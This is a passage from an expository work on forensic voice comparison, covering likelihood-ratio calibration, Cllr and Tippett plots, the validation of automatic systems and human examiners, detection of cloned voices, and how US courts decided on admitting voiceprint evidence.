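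Calibration also has a theoretical drawback. Vergeer (2026), in *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science*, argues that a ratio rescaled after it is computed describes how probable the score is under each proposition, rather than how probable the voices are, and so no longer means similarity divided by typicality. Vergeer prefers models that are accurate enough to need no rescaling, and cites work that lowered the Cllr of one speaker-comparison system from 0.189 to 0.163 by reshaping its embeddings to fit the model's assumptions. But in Vergeer's own experiments on glass fragments, a system with calibration added afterwards still performed about 1.5 times better on Cllr.

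A single number can't show where the errors are, so practitioners also draw a Tippett plot. The horizontal axis shows the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, with 0 (a ratio of 1) in the middle. One curve rises to the right, showing the proportion of same-speaker pairs with ratios at or below each value. The other rises to the left, showing the proportion of different-speaker pairs with ratios at or above each value. The heights of the curves at 0 are the proportions of each kind of pair whose ratios don't support the correct answer. In the four-pair example, both heights are one half.

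The different-speaker curve at +2 gives the proportion of different-speaker pairs with ratios of 100 or more. In a perfectly calibrated system, this proportion can't exceed 1%, because ratios that high must be at least 100 times as common among same-speaker pairs, and at most 100% of same-speaker pairs can have them. If the curve is at 5% there, the system overstates the strength of the evidence.

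Miscalibration also shows up in the overall shape of the plot. If both curves sit too far to the right, all the ratios are too large. If both are too steep, the ratios are too close to 1. In an example by Morrison and colleagues using artificial data, calibrating a system lowers its Cllr from 1.068 to 0.698 and moves the crossing point of the curves close to 0. A better system, also calibrated, has a Cllr of 0.307 and shallower curves that cross lower down.

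### Ten systems on one case

Until 2016, forensic systems were hard to compare because laboratories tested them on different recordings. Two researchers then released a common set, forensic_eval_01, that reproduced the conditions of a real case, and invited others to test their systems on it. Before receiving the recordings, participants had to agree to submit a paper, which presumably made it harder to withhold a bad result. *Multi-laboratory evaluation of forensic voice comparison systems* (Morrison and Enzinger, 2019) summarises the results.

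The speakers were Australian men. Each questioned recording had 46 seconds of speech from a heavily compressed landline call with people talking in the background. Each known recording had 126 seconds of speech from an interview in an echoing room with a noisy ventilation system. About a week or more separated the two recordings. The 61 test speakers gave 111 same-speaker pairs and 6,720 different-speaker pairs, and another 105 speakers were available for training.

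The table shows the best version of each system. The oldest type, the Gaussian mixture model, describes the distribution of short-term sound measurements directly. An i-vector system condenses that description into a fixed-length list of numbers, and an x-vector system gets its list from a neural network.

| System | Type | Cllr | Discrimination part | Calibration part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batvox 3.1 | Gaussian mixture | 0.593 | 0.396 | 0.198 |
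| MSR toolkit | Gaussian mixture | 0.576 | 0.444 | 0.132 |
| MSR toolkit | i-vector | 0.449 | 0.301 | 0.148 |
| Batvox 4.1 | i-vector | 0.365 | 0.317 | 0.048 |
| Phonexia XL3 | i-vector with neural network | 0.294 | 0.231 | 0.063 |
| Nuance 9.2 | i-vector | 0.285 | 0.161 | 0.124 |
| VOCALISE 2017B | i-vector | 0.267 | 0.239 | 0.029 |
| Nuance 11.1 | i-vector with neural network | 0.255 | 0.124 | 0.130 |
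| VOCALISE 2019A | x-vector | 0.246 | 0.189 | 0.057 |
| Phonexia BETA4 | x-vector | 0.208 | 0.098 | 0.110 |

Newer types of system generally did better, but calibration also affected the ranking. Nuance 11.1 separated speakers better than VOCALISE 2019A but scored slightly worse overall because its likelihood ratios were less well calibrated. Calibration accounted for more than half of the winning system's remaining Cllr. Morrison and Enzinger report that the calibration designs in Batvox 3.1 and the Phonexia systems caused miscalibration.

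Systems tuned on recordings from the case conditions outperformed systems trained only on other material, and using more of these recordings improved performance further. For every type of system except the oldest, the best approach was to train first on a large general collection and then adapt the system to the case.

These figures are probably a little optimistic, since choosing the best version of each system after seeing the test results favours versions that scored well by chance. They also come from one set of conditions, and Morrison and Enzinger warn that the ranking could change in another case.

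### E3FS3 and a case with telephone calls

Weber and colleagues first ran E3FS3 on the forensic_eval_01 recordings, and its Cllr of 0.208 equalled the best earlier result. They then prepared it for a real case. The speakers of interest were women with Australian accents who had contacted call centres by mobile phone, and the calls had passed through several compression formats.

The team took recordings from a research database and simulated the chain of phone networks and compression in software. They tested men's voices first and reserved the women's recordings for the final validation, so that if the men's results were poor, they could improve the system without tuning it to the validation data. The men's results were good, so the team changed nothing. The women's test used 108 same-speaker pairs and 11,556 different-speaker pairs for each combination of three formats and ten durations,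 about 350,000 comparisons in total. Tosi's examiners made a tenth as many in two years.

These are the lowest and highest Cllr values across the three formats:

| Speech in the questioned recording | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.33 to 0.38 | 0.37 to 0.46 |
| 10 seconds | 0.16 to 0.25 | 0.24 to 0.35 |
| 30 seconds | 0.09 to 0.10 | 0.12 to 0.15 |
| 60 seconds | 0.07 to 0.09 | 0.11 to 0.12 |
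| 180 seconds | 0.06 to 0.08 | 0.07 to 0.10 |

Performance improved quickly up to about 30 seconds and levelled off by 60 seconds for men and 90 seconds for women. Cllr was lower for men in 29 of the 30 combinations. The team couldn't tell whether this came from the training data, the larger number of women in the test or a real difference between male and female voices. Using only the men's results in the women's case would have overstated how well the system worked.

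The 45-second speech samples from men in this test closely resembled those in forensic_eval_01 in speaker sex, accent and duration. The same system had a Cllr between 0.057 and 0.118 in this test, compared with 0.208 in the earlier one. Weber and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the poorer recordings in forensic_eval_01. A Cllr therefore describes a system's performance under particular conditions, so a vendor can't simply advertise one value for a product.

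The team also took precautions against bias. One practitioner marked the speech in the questioned recordings and another did the known recordings, so neither listened closely to both. A third checked their work, waiting two months between the two sets to avoid comparing the voices from memory. However, the developers validated their own system, and they left out some poor questioned recordings that seemed unlikely to give strong evidence either way, so the results don't cover the hardest material in the case.

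### The 2021 consensus

E3FS3's validation followed the recommendations in a statement that Morrison and colleagues had published in 2021, after about a year of meetings and written comments. The organisers invited 21 people, 12 of whom took part in the first meeting. The final statement had 13 authors, two of them anonymous, and seven further supporters. Many had experience of validating this kind of system, so the statement reflects agreement among specialists in the approach. It covers only systems that calculate numerical likelihood ratios from data and does not address the dispute over experts who rely on their own judgement.

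The main recommendations to practitioners are:

- State both propositions, including the relevant population, so that the court knows which question the ratio answers.
- Describe the conditions of the questioned and known recordings.
- Match the calibration data, as well as the validation data, to the speakers and conditions of the case.
- Keep test speakers out of every part of the training, including the calibration model.
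- Give the court a Tippett plot and a Cllr value, and say whether there are signs of miscalibration.
- Check that the ratio in the case lies within the range of ratios in the validation, or only just beyond it.

Keeping the training and test speakers separate is difficult when suitable recordings are scarce, so the statement allows cross-validation. To calibrate the score for a pair of speakers A and B, the practitioner fits the calibration model to all the pairs that involve neither A nor B, then repeats this for every other pair. This uses all the recordings while keeping each pair's speakers out of the data used to calibrate their score.

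The range check guards against mistakes. If the ratios in the validation ran from 1/1,000 to 100 and the ratio in the case was 10,000, Morrison and colleagues would be suspicious, because the test data probably don't represent the speaker or the recordings. In the E3FS3 tests, five seconds of speech supported ratios in the hundreds, and 30 seconds or more supported ratios in the thousands for the same speaker and in the tens of thousands for different speakers.

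A practitioner should also stop before comparing the two recordings if there is no suitable validation for the case, or if the validation shows poor calibration that a new or improved calibration model can't fix. The practitioner can use an existing validation report if its conditions are close enough to those of the case, and can combine several reports if the case falls between them.

This differs from abstention at the FBI, whose examiners could look at a pair and then decline to decide. Under the 2021 rules, the decision whether to proceed comes before the comparison, so an awkward result can't be the reason for stopping. But the statement doesn't require laboratories to publish how many cases they turn away, so outsiders can't tell how much casework the method covers. Where data are too thin for a defensible number, Yang and colleagues would allow a verbal scale instead of stopping,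 provided that the expert explains the reasoning, the evidence behind it and the uncertainty.

### Is 1 the right threshold?

Morrison and colleagues recommend accepting any Cllr below 1, as long as the system is well calibrated. Although a lawyer might reasonably want a stricter limit, such as 0.5, they argue that a weak but well-calibrated system mostly produces likelihood ratios close to 1, so the court can see that the evidence is weak. Rejecting such evidence is a version of the "defence attorney's fallacy", which dismisses evidence because it can't settle the case alone. But five independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of 3 each have a combined ratio of 243.

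In *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024) found no sensible benchmark for Cllr in 136 publications on automated systems. The speaker-recognition values they selected ranged from 0.0002 to 0.98 and depended heavily on the dataset. This is a good argument against using Cllr as a general quality mark, because a limit of 0.5 would partly reward laboratories for choosing easy recordings.

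A stricter limit wouldn't necessarily catch dangerous systems either. A system could give every same-speaker pair a ratio of 10, 99% of different-speaker pairs a ratio of 0.1, and the other 1% a ratio of 1,000. Its Cllr would be about 0.19, better than any result in forensic_eval_01, yet it would produce very strong false evidence against one innocent suspect in a hundred. A Tippett plot would show the problem, since a well-calibrated system can't give ratios that high to more than one different-speaker pair in a thousand. But the 2021 statement relies on practitioners to notice this and sets no limit on miscalibration.

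The argument depends on the ratios being as well calibrated in the case as they were in validation, because combining weak evidence can compound errors in its stated strength. If the five ratios of 3 should each have been 1.5, their true combined strength is about 7.6 instead of 243.

Cllr is also an average with its own uncertainty. A system that scores 0.97 on a few dozen speakers might well score above 1 on a few dozen others, and the threshold does not account for this. The average also includes many pairs of people who sound nothing alike. Weber and colleagues note that police are unlikely to submit such pairs for comparison, so including them in a test probably makes the system look better than it would in real cases. An innocent suspect who came to police attention because he sounds like the caller faces a higher risk of error than the average suggests. One remedy is to define the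 relevant population more narrowly, as people who sound broadly like the caller.

Finally, van Lierop and colleagues point out that Cllr treats misleading evidence against an innocent person and misleading evidence in favour of a guilty one as equally bad, which many courts would not. Courts also have a different standard for usefulness. A Cllr below 1 means that a system is better than no information, but a judge can already listen to the recordings, and expert evidence in common-law courts has to help judges or jurors do something they couldn't do unaided (Basu et al., 2022).

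The threshold of 1 is therefore defensible as a minimum, but passing it does little to show that the evidence is strong or that the validation fits the case.

### How much depends on the choice of test data

Morrison and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether the test data are close enough to the case is a subjective judgement. They want practitioners to tell the court so and to describe the data fully enough for another expert to disagree. They argue that because practitioners make this judgement before anyone knows the result, it leaves less room for bias than a subjective conclusion would. This is an improvement on the voiceprint examiners' approach, but results from 2025 and 2026 show that the choice of data can matter a great deal.

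Language is one example. Reuter and Jessen (2025), in *On the influence of language similarity in non-target speaker verification trials*, measured the similarity scores that a common neural-network system gave to pairs of different people. The system's equal error rate on a standard benchmark was 0.90%. The average score for two different women was 0.121 when both spoke English, the main language in its training data, and 0.392 when both spoke Mandarin. A calibration model trained on English speakers would probably greatly overstate the strength of the Mandarin scores as evidence that two recordings came from the same person. Reuter and Jessen didn't test calibration, but they raise this kind of bias as a concern when no data in the right language are available.

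A different problem arises when the two recordings are in different languages. In a conference abstract for the forensic phoneticians' association (IAFPA, 2025), Meike de Boer and Willemijn Heeren compared recordings of 47 people who spoke Dutch as a first language and English as a second. They used phonetic measurements of "uh", "um", "m" and "s" instead of an automatic system. Cllr was 0.63 when both recordings were in Dutch and 0.67 when both were in English. When the languages differed, it rose to between 0.83 and 0.97.

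Comparisons between Dutch and English recordings produced both the highest Cllr, 0.97, when the background speakers spoke English, and one of the lower values, 0.84, when they spoke Dutch. Both are below the threshold of 1, but where Cllr was 0.97, the median same-speaker ratio was only about 1.3, which would hardly influence a court. Restricting the analysis to measurements that changed little between languages brought both Cllr values to 0.80.

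In another abstract from the IAFPA conference, Grace Cao and colleagues tested an x-vector system on 51 trilingual women from Hong Kong. When they compared Cantonese recordings with English ones, the system did worse for women who spoke better English. The researchers suggest that fluent speakers may develop a separate way of articulating each language. A validation on people with a weak second language could therefore overstate the system's accuracy for a fluent suspect.

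Newer results on recording length broadly agree with the E3FS3 tests. Wang, Zhang and Chan (2026), in *Validation of an embedding-based forensic voice comparison system using short speech samples*, tested 90 Cantonese and 90 Northeast Mandarin speakers. With two seconds of speech and 20 calibration speakers, Cllr was 0.702 for Cantonese and 0.884 for Mandarin. The best results, with 19 or 20 seconds of speech and more calibration speakers, were 0.112 for Cantonese and 0.172 for Mandarin. Most of the improvement came in the first 10 seconds. The number of calibration speakers mattered much less, although results fluctuated more with fewer than 30.

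The recording channel is harder to reproduce than the duration. *Forensic Automatic Speaker Recognition*, a master's thesis (Njegovec, 2025), compared high-quality recordings passed through phone compression software with real telephone intercepts of the same speech. Mismatched compression caused a significant loss of performance, and the simulations did not replicate real phone networks well. This matters for the E3FS3 case, where the team had simulated the phone chain. Mismatched compression formats made no consistent difference in their tests, but all of those formats were simulated, so the tests couldn't show how well the simulation matched the real calls.

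A newer system can also perform worse than an older one. Harrington, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *Variability in performance across four generations of automatic speaker recognition systems*, compared four generations on mobile-phone calls by 48 British men. Cllr was 0.97 for the Gaussian mixture model, 0.67 for i-vectors, 0.13 for x-vectors and 0.27 for the newest type, ECAPA-TDNN. The researchers suspect that ECAPA-TDNN did worse than x-vectors because they had trained it on narrow-band telephone speech, while its best published results came from higher-quality audio. The scoring method may also have contributed, because ECAPA-TDNN used a plain similarity score, while the x-vector system's score took typicality into account.

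The x-vector system performed very well on average, but its accuracy varied widely between speakers. It separated 38 of the 48 men perfectly from everyone else, but one man had an equal error rate of almost 28%. For eight of the ten men it did not separate perfectly, the errors came largely from a single recording that differed from the speaker's others in background noise, voice quality or vocal effort. For the remaining two, nearly all the overlap between same-speaker and different-speaker scores came from comparisons with one particular other man. Even if a practitioner matches the accent, phone line and duration perfectly, the average can be badly misleading for a particular suspect or recording.

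## Testing human examiners and facing cloned voices, 2014 to 2026

The 2021 consensus statement covers only systems that calculate numerical likelihood ratios, so it does not explain how to validate a human expert. In auditory-acoustic analysis, a trained phonetician listens closely to two recordings, measures features such as pitch and formants, and judges what the similarities and differences mean. An English appeal court declined to admit software-based evidence in R v Slade (2015), and British courts still relied on auditory-acoustic analysis in 2023.

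Kirchhübel, Brown and Foulkes (2023), in *What does method validation look like for forensic voice comparison*, use pitch to show how much depends on the analyst. The analyst decides whether the recordings are good enough to measure, picks stretches where the speaker is talking equally loudly, and chooses the software, its settings and the type of average. Different choices could produce a different figure in hertz. The analyst must then judge how unusual the features the recordings share are, and whether the differences come from the situation or from a second speaker.

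Some British practitioners had suggested validating each feature separately. Kirchhübel and colleagues object that this would take an enormous number of tests, because each feature would need testing across many accents and recording conditions. Many measurements are also estimates with no true value to check them against. Even if every feature passed, the final judgement that combines them would still need testing. Kirchhübel and colleagues conclude that the method can't be separated from the person using it, so validating it means testing the analyst.

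### One mock case

They tried this on Kirchhübel herself, on behalf of a small firm called Soundscape Voice Evidence. Brown picked nine pairs of recordings of men from a government dataset, then chose the most suitable pair with two other speech researchers. In one recording, a man reported a crime by telephone, and in the other, a man some distance from the microphone asked a car dealership about buying a car. One recording had about 60 seconds of speech and the other about 80.

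Kirchhübel knew it was a test but handled it like a real case and wrote a full report. Foulkes, an academic from outside the firm, did not know the answer and compared the recordings himself before reading her notes. Their average pitch measurements were identical and their other observations very similar. Both correctly favoured a single speaker, with Kirchhübel finding "moderately strong" support and Foulkes "moderate" support. The exercise cost about 5% of the firm's annual turnover.

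A review like this can catch a bad measurement or an unjustified inference even when the conclusion is correct. But two analysts with similar training can agree and both be wrong, and someone guessing would get a single pair right half the time. Because the two recordings came from the same man, the test also couldn't have revealed a false identification, the kind of error that can help convict an innocent person.

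Kirchhübel and colleagues accept that one pair is a small test. They propose that analysts build a portfolio throughout their careers, with comparisons covering different accents and recording conditions, exercises on particular skills such as vowel analysis, and thorough reviews by outsiders.

### Morrison's objection and the 2,000-hour reply

Geoffrey Morrison, lead author of the consensus statement, responded with a letter, *A single test pair does not a method validation make* (2023). He suggested that a practical validation set might contain pairs of recordings from between the upper tens and the low hundreds of speakers. He thought the statement's recommendations could cover other approaches with minor changes of wording. If testing human analysts on this scale was impractical, he proposed using software under human supervision instead. Kirchhübel and her co-authors quote and answer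 the letter in *Realistic solutions for practising forensic scientists* (2023).

The reply puts a figure on the impracticality:

(100 same-speaker tests + 100 different-speaker tests) × 10 hours = 2,000 hours

That is 50 working weeks for one analyst, who would have to repeat the exercise for any case with substantially different speakers or recordings. The reply also argues that many recordings are too poor for software, so a software-only rule would leave a huge number of cases unanalysed.

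Britain had about five sole practitioners and one firm with four analysts, so 2,000 hours is a lot of work for them, but it is not much for a publicly funded study. The Michigan State voiceprint examiners spent more than 8,700 hours on almost 35,000 comparisons, at about 15 minutes each. Ten analysts could also share 200 pairs and spend 200 hours each. That would give a reasonable estimate of the group's error rate, but only 20 results per person, and an analyst who is wrong 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting all 20 right. If Kirchhübel and colleagues are right that the method depends on the person, the group's error rate is an imperfect guide to any one analyst's.

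The argument about poor recordings is harder to assess because the reply doesn't report how many cases are affected or how accurate analysts are in those cases. Recordings that are too noisy for software may well be too noisy for phoneticians.

Both sides want validation with realistic recordings, but they disagree about what to do when enough of it is impractical. Morrison would stop using the method, while Kirchhübel and colleagues would accept weaker evidence that the analyst is competent. Both sides have a commercial interest, since Morrison directs a company that sells forensic voice comparisons and Kirchhübel and Brown work for another.

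A shared test could settle much of this. Practising analysts and a calibrated system would judge the same pairs of recordings, including some that laboratories consider unfit for software and some of different speakers who sound alike. The organisers would count every refusal to answer. If the analysts did well on the recordings that the software couldn't handle, there would be a strong case for keeping human analysts. If they did no better than chance, laboratories would lose nothing by leaving those recordings unanalysed.

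Analysts who avoid numbers could still take part. Suppose they reported "moderate support" for a single speaker in 30 of 100 same-speaker pairs and 3 of 100 different-speaker pairs. The phrase would then have a likelihood ratio of about 10, whatever they meant by it.

The evidence is thin but fairly encouraging for the analysts. *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts* (Basu, Bali and colleagues, 2022) reviews evaluations that a US standards agency ran in 2010 and 2012. Analysts using auditory-acoustic methods matched an automatic system in one comparison and beat one in another. But most participants in 2010 judged only 15 pairs of recordings, and the organisers had chosen different-speaker pairs that earlier software got wrong. The software of the time was also much weaker than today's.

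### Lay listeners against a validated system

If no expert testifies, judges and jurors may compare the voices themselves. Basu and colleagues tested how well they might do, using recordings that reproduced the noisy call and echoing interview room of the forensic_eval_01 case. They cut each recording to about 15 seconds and made 31 same-speaker and 30 different-speaker pairs. All 169 listeners had university degrees because they were standing in for judges. For each pair, the listeners decided whether the voices' properties were more likely if the speakers were the same person or different people, and wrote down how many times more likely, in effect giving a likelihood ratio.

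The automatic system, E3FS3, had a Cllr of 0.42 on these pairs. The best listener had 0.51, and 104 of the 169 listeners scored 1 or worse, so a court would have done at least as well without their judgments. Australians, who knew the accent, did somewhat better than North Americans, and Spanish speakers did worst.

Cllr is a harsh measure for people who aren't used to giving likelihood ratios. Someone who is right about 80% of both kinds of pairs but always answers "100 times" gets a Cllr of about 1.34, which is worse than the 1 they would get for answers that carried no information. The same person answering "4 times" would get 0.72. But the software was also more accurate than every listener. It was right about 87% of the pairs.

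Another 57 listeners could see the system's likelihood ratio for each pair and its validation results. They did better than people who had only listened, but none had a better Cllr than the system alone. The best listener, with a Cllr of 0.43, stayed close to the system's likelihood ratios. Laboratories that combine human judgment with an automatic system, as van der Vloed and Cambier-Langeveld describe in *How we use automatic speaker comparison in forensic practice* (2023), therefore cannot assume that the combination performs better than the system alone. A trained phonetician may have more to add than a lay listener, but the combination still needs to be tested separately.

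More than 90% of the listeners leaned more towards "different speakers" than the software did. Basu, Weber and colleagues (2023), in the second paper of the series, tested whether the poor recordings caused this bias. Warning listeners that the recording conditions would make the voices sound less alike didn't reduce it. Listeners were more accurate with clean versions of the same speech, but the bias remained and may have grown. The system's Cllr on the clean recordings was 0.10, against 0.23 for the best listener. The difference in the number of errors was small, with the system making one mistake in 58 pairs and the best listener making two.

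Bali, Basu and colleagues (2024) then tested groups as a stand-in for juries. Twenty-three groups of 5 to 12 people discussed 12 pairs by video call and agreed on an answer for each. The groups did much better than individuals. The software had a better Cllr than 18 of the groups but a lower error rate than only about half of them. The researchers had chosen pairs from across the software's range of results, so a larger share than usual were difficult for the software. Twelve pairs are also too few to rank the groups precisely.

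These experiments are good evidence against judges trusting their own ears over a validated system, at least with recordings like these. They don't settle the dispute about phoneticians, because the participants weren't phoneticians.

### Contextual bias and blind procedures

The listeners in these experiments knew nothing about a criminal case. A judge or juror usually knows that the police charged the defendant, and may have heard other evidence before listening to the tape. This background information can change how they perceive or interpret the recording, an effect called contextual bias. Basu and colleagues point out that the court may then count the other evidence twice. Such context would presumably push listeners towards "same speaker", the opposite of the bias in the experiments, but the researchers didn't test this.

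Experts face the same problem. In a large laboratory, a case manager can read the police file and pass on only the recordings and the information needed to analyse them, but a sole practitioner has to read the detective's email before comparing the voices.

One partial remedy is "blind grouping", which Cambier-Langeveld, van Rossum and Vermeulen proposed in *Whose voice is that?* (2014) as a supplement to auditory-acoustic analysis. The expert receives anonymous clips and sorts them by speaker, using anything from detailed measurements to an overall impression. If the clips include other people's voices, the expert can't simply confirm that the suspect matches. Blind grouping could also make testing more efficient, which is one reason Kirchhübel and colleagues include it in their portfolio. Sorting 20 clips involves judging 190 pairs, although these judgements aren't independent of each other.

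Blind review is another option. Foulkes reached his conclusion before seeing Kirchhübel's, so her opinion couldn't sway him. But he worked from sound files that she had edited, so any bias in her choice of material would have carried over into his analysis.

The most demanding procedure is a covert test, in which the analyst believes a mock case is real. Kirchhübel and colleagues consider this impractical for small firms, since someone would have to pose as a client from the first enquiry. They also doubt it would reveal much more than an open test, because an incompetent analyst should fail both. That is reasonable for testing competence, but an analyst who knows about the test may take more care than usual, and a mock case with no police theory can't show whether one would influence the result.

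### Two Czech examiners and cloned voices

All the tests so far used human speech. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026), by Malinka, Firc and colleagues, studied how forensic examiners responded to synthetic copies of real people's voices. Only three people in the Czech Republic routinely did forensic voice casework, and two of them took part.

For each of four Czech public figures, the researchers used a genuine recording, two full clones and two partial clones, in which one synthetic sentence replaced a genuine one. Each recording was four sentences long. YourTTS, an open-source system from 2022, produced one full and one partial clone of each person. ElevenLabs, a commercial service, produced the others in 2024. Each system needed only about three minutes of the person's speech.

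The examiners first listened without forensic tools and labelled each sentence as genuine or synthetic. Together they identified as synthetic 84% of the sentences in the full YourTTS clones and 63% of those in the ElevenLabs clones. On a similar English set, the figures were 94% and 65%, so working in a second language probably doesn't explain the lower rate for ElevenLabs.

The two examiners behind the 63% figure made opposite errors. Examiner A labelled all 16 genuine sentences correctly but labelled only 4 of the 16 ElevenLabs sentences as synthetic. Examiner B labelled all 16 ElevenLabs sentences correctly but also labelled 11 of the 16 genuine sentences as synthetic. A's verdict of "genuine" was therefore only 1.3 times as likely for a genuine sentence as for an ElevenLabs one (16 against 12), and B's verdict of "synthetic" was only about 1.5 times as likely for an ElevenLabs sentence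 as for a genuine one (16 against 11). Both examiners seem to have known they were struggling, since they made none of their 46 errors on the Czech recordings with high certainty.

Examiner A then analysed all 20 Czech recordings, comparing each with a separate genuine recording of the same person. The examiner used the usual casework tools, including software that produced a likelihood ratio, and had instructions to consider that some recordings might be synthetic.

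| Recordings (four of each type) | Likelihood ratio for same speaker | Flagged as possibly synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.1 to 388 | None |
| YourTTS, full clone | 0.00000009 to 0.97 | All four |
| ElevenLabs, full clone | 0.002, 4.6, 14.9 and 32.7 | The first two |
| YourTTS, one cloned sentence | 215 in one case | All four |
| ElevenLabs, one cloned sentence | 6.6 to 85.7 | One |

Two of the four full ElevenLabs clones therefore got ratios of 14.9 and 32.7, well within the genuine range, and were not flagged. The one with 32.7 had an average pitch of about 114 Hz, against 88 Hz in the reference recording. That difference needn't raise suspicion, because a real speaker's pitch varies too.

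The partial clones had a further advantage because the software calculated one ratio for the whole recording, and three of the four sentences really came from the speaker. Careful listening sometimes helped. For example, an oddity lasting a few seconds led the examiner to flag the recording whose ratio was 215. But the procedure had no validated way to weigh such an observation.

This is a very small study. Two misses out of four are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%, and only one examiner did the full analysis, with one software system. Malinka and colleagues claim to show only that the failure can happen, not how often it does. The clones were probably easier to catch than in real cases, because the examiner was expecting them and the ElevenLabs samples were already two years old. But other examiners might do better, particularly with a procedure designed to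 detect synthetic speech.

### Why a match can't rule out a clone

The likelihood ratios weren't necessarily wrong. They compared two explanations, that the suspect spoke or that someone else did, and a clone of the suspect's voice is a third. A good clone reproduces the characteristics that the software uses to recognise the suspect, so a high ratio is to be expected.

Suppose that, before the voice evidence, the relative probabilities of the suspect, another person and a clone are 10 to 100 to 1. The recording is 30 times as probable if the suspect spoke as if another person did, and a clone would produce the same result as the suspect. Multiplying each prior by the corresponding strength gives:

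10 × 30 : 100 × 1 : 1 × 30 = 300 : 100 : 30

The evidence makes another speaker much less likely, but the suspect is still ten times as probable as a clone. The probability that the suspect spoke is about 70%. If the defence had good reason to think that a clone was initially as likely as the suspect, the odds for the suspect, another speaker and a clone would be 300 to 100 to 300, and the probability that the suspect spoke would fall to 43%.

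More validation on human speakers wouldn't solve this problem, either for software or for phoneticians. A system could have an excellent Cllr on thousands of pairs of human voices and still be unable to tell a person from a clone, because those tests only measure how well it tells people apart. Distinguishing human from synthetic speech is a different task and needs its own tests.

Malinka and colleagues recommend reporting the two answers separately. An examiner should use a deepfake detector's score only if the laboratory has validated and calibrated the detector on genuine and synthetic speech that resembles the case. That speech should be similar in language, channel, length and, where possible, the type of cloning system. If a recording might be partly synthetic, the examiner should test short segments as well as the whole recording.

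These requirements are much the same as those in the 2021 statement for voice comparison, but they may be harder to meet. Men's voices won't change much before the next trial, whereas a new cloning system can make a detector's validation out of date. If a laboratory can't obtain suitable test material, Malinka and colleagues advise it to report the recording's origin as inconclusive. The court can still use the speaker-comparison result if it has other grounds to believe that a person was speaking.

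## How courts decided on voice evidence, 1966 to 2026

Before a jury can hear an expert compare voices, a judge must decide whether to admit the evidence. If it is admitted, the jury decides how much weight it deserves. A judge who doubts the method can exclude the expert, or allow the testimony and let the other side raise the doubts in cross-examination. American courts split over voiceprints largely because they disagreed about which to do.

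The earliest case was *United States v. Wright*, which military courts ruled on in 1966 and 1967. They asked mainly whether the witness was qualified as an expert, and left the people deciding the case to judge the value of the method.

### General acceptance, and by whom

Many civilian courts followed *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 ruling on an early lie detector. Under the Frye test, a scientific method is admissible only if it is generally accepted in its field. This spares judges from assessing the science themselves, but they still have to decide who belongs to the field.

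In *People v. King* (1968), a man convicted of burning down a drugstore in the Watts area of Los Angeles challenged Lawrence Kersta's voiceprint testimony. Kersta, who had a financial interest because he made and sold the machines, had defended his method as being as infallible as fingerprinting. All seven defence witnesses, who were scientists, engineers and a former colleague from Bell Laboratories, testified that it was not certain enough for a court of law and that Kersta lacked the training to interpret spectrograms. The California Court of Appeal ruled the evidence inadmissible.

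The ruling applied only to the evidence then before the court. The larger Michigan State study later gave supporters of voiceprints new evidence, and in *Hodo v. Superior Court* (1973) another panel of the same court accepted the technique.

Judges in Washington, D.C., disagreed about whether to admit voiceprint evidence. In *United States v. Raymond* (1972), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia read the scientists' objections as doubts about whether Kersta's experiment proved the method reliable, not about whether the method could work. A better experiment could answer those doubts, and the trial judge admitted the evidence. On appeal, in *United States v. Addison* (1974), the D.C. Circuit held that voiceprints had not gained general acceptance, although it upheld the convictions on other grounds. It valued the Frye test because the test leaves the decision to the people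 best qualified to judge a method. By then Richard Bolt and his colleagues had published their second critique, so a court that considered the views of speech scientists as a whole could hardly find agreement.

Other courts looked for acceptance among different groups. When the highest court in Massachusetts admitted voiceprints in *Commonwealth v. Lykus* (1975), it looked for acceptance among those who would be expected to be familiar with the technique, who were often the people who used it.

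The Supreme Court of California rejected this kind of narrow reading in *People v. Kelly* (1976). The prosecution had relied on a single expert, Ernest Nash, to show that scientists accepted the method. Nash was a Michigan police officer who had co-written the Michigan State study. The court doubted that someone who had built a career on voiceprints could speak impartially for the scientific community, and it ruled that the prosecution had not shown general acceptance. California lawyers still call the state's test for new scientific evidence "Kelly/Frye".

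A court's choice of the relevant community could therefore decide the case. Practitioners know a technique well but have reasons to defend it, and the more independent outside scientists may not have studied it. The National Research Council's critical report of 1979 suggests that including outside scientists worked better for voiceprints.

### Leaving the doubts to the jury

Some courts did not require general acceptance. In *State v. Williams* (1978), Maine's highest court asked whether the evidence was relevant and would help the jury. It admitted the voiceprint and left the jury to decide how much weight to give it in light of the scientific dispute.

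The same year, a federal appeals court in New York decided a separate case, *United States v. Williams*. In addition to considering how much support the method had under the Frye test, the court asked whether the prosecution had laid a proper foundation for calling the evidence reliable and unlikely to mislead, as *Assessing the Admissibility of a New Generation of Forensic Voice Comparison Testimony* (Morrison and Thompson, 2017) explains. Another federal appeals court took the same approach in *United States v. Smith* (1989). Both courts considered the Michigan State study, and both upheld the decision to admit voiceprints.

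In published rulings from 1967 to 1999, courts admitted voice comparison evidence 22 times and excluded it 15 times, according to a count cited by Morrison and Thompson. In *United States v. Maivia* (1990), the federal district court in Hawaii listed four federal appeals courts that allowed voiceprints and one, the D.C. Circuit, that did not.

Leaving doubts to the jury is reasonable if the jury can evaluate them. With voiceprints, jurors had to work out which of the Michigan State study's very different error rates, if any, applied to a threatening telephone call. They would need a good cross-examiner and probably an opposing expert to do this, but the defence might not call an expert. In *United States v. Drones* (2000), a federal appeals court found it reasonable that a defence lawyer had not called a voice expert, because the law on such experts was so uncertain.

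### Daubert and the end of voiceprints in court

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court replaced the Frye test in federal courts. It told judges to act as gatekeepers who check that scientific evidence is valid as well as relevant. Many states followed, although others, including California and New York, kept versions of Frye. Judges applying *Daubert* consider:

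- whether anyone has tested the method, and its known or potential error rate
- whether the method has been through peer review and publication
- whether there are standards for carrying it out
- whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it

The evidence must also fit the dispute. In later cases the Supreme Court stressed that a generally sound method may not support an expert's particular conclusion. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), for example, it let a trial judge exclude experts who had relied on animal studies to explain a man's cancer. Morrison and Thompson apply the same reasoning to voice evidence. They argue that a judge should consider the test results only if the test recordings represent the right population and the conditions of the case, and should otherwise exclude the evidence. On this view, no ruling can make a whole approach admissible in all future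 cases.

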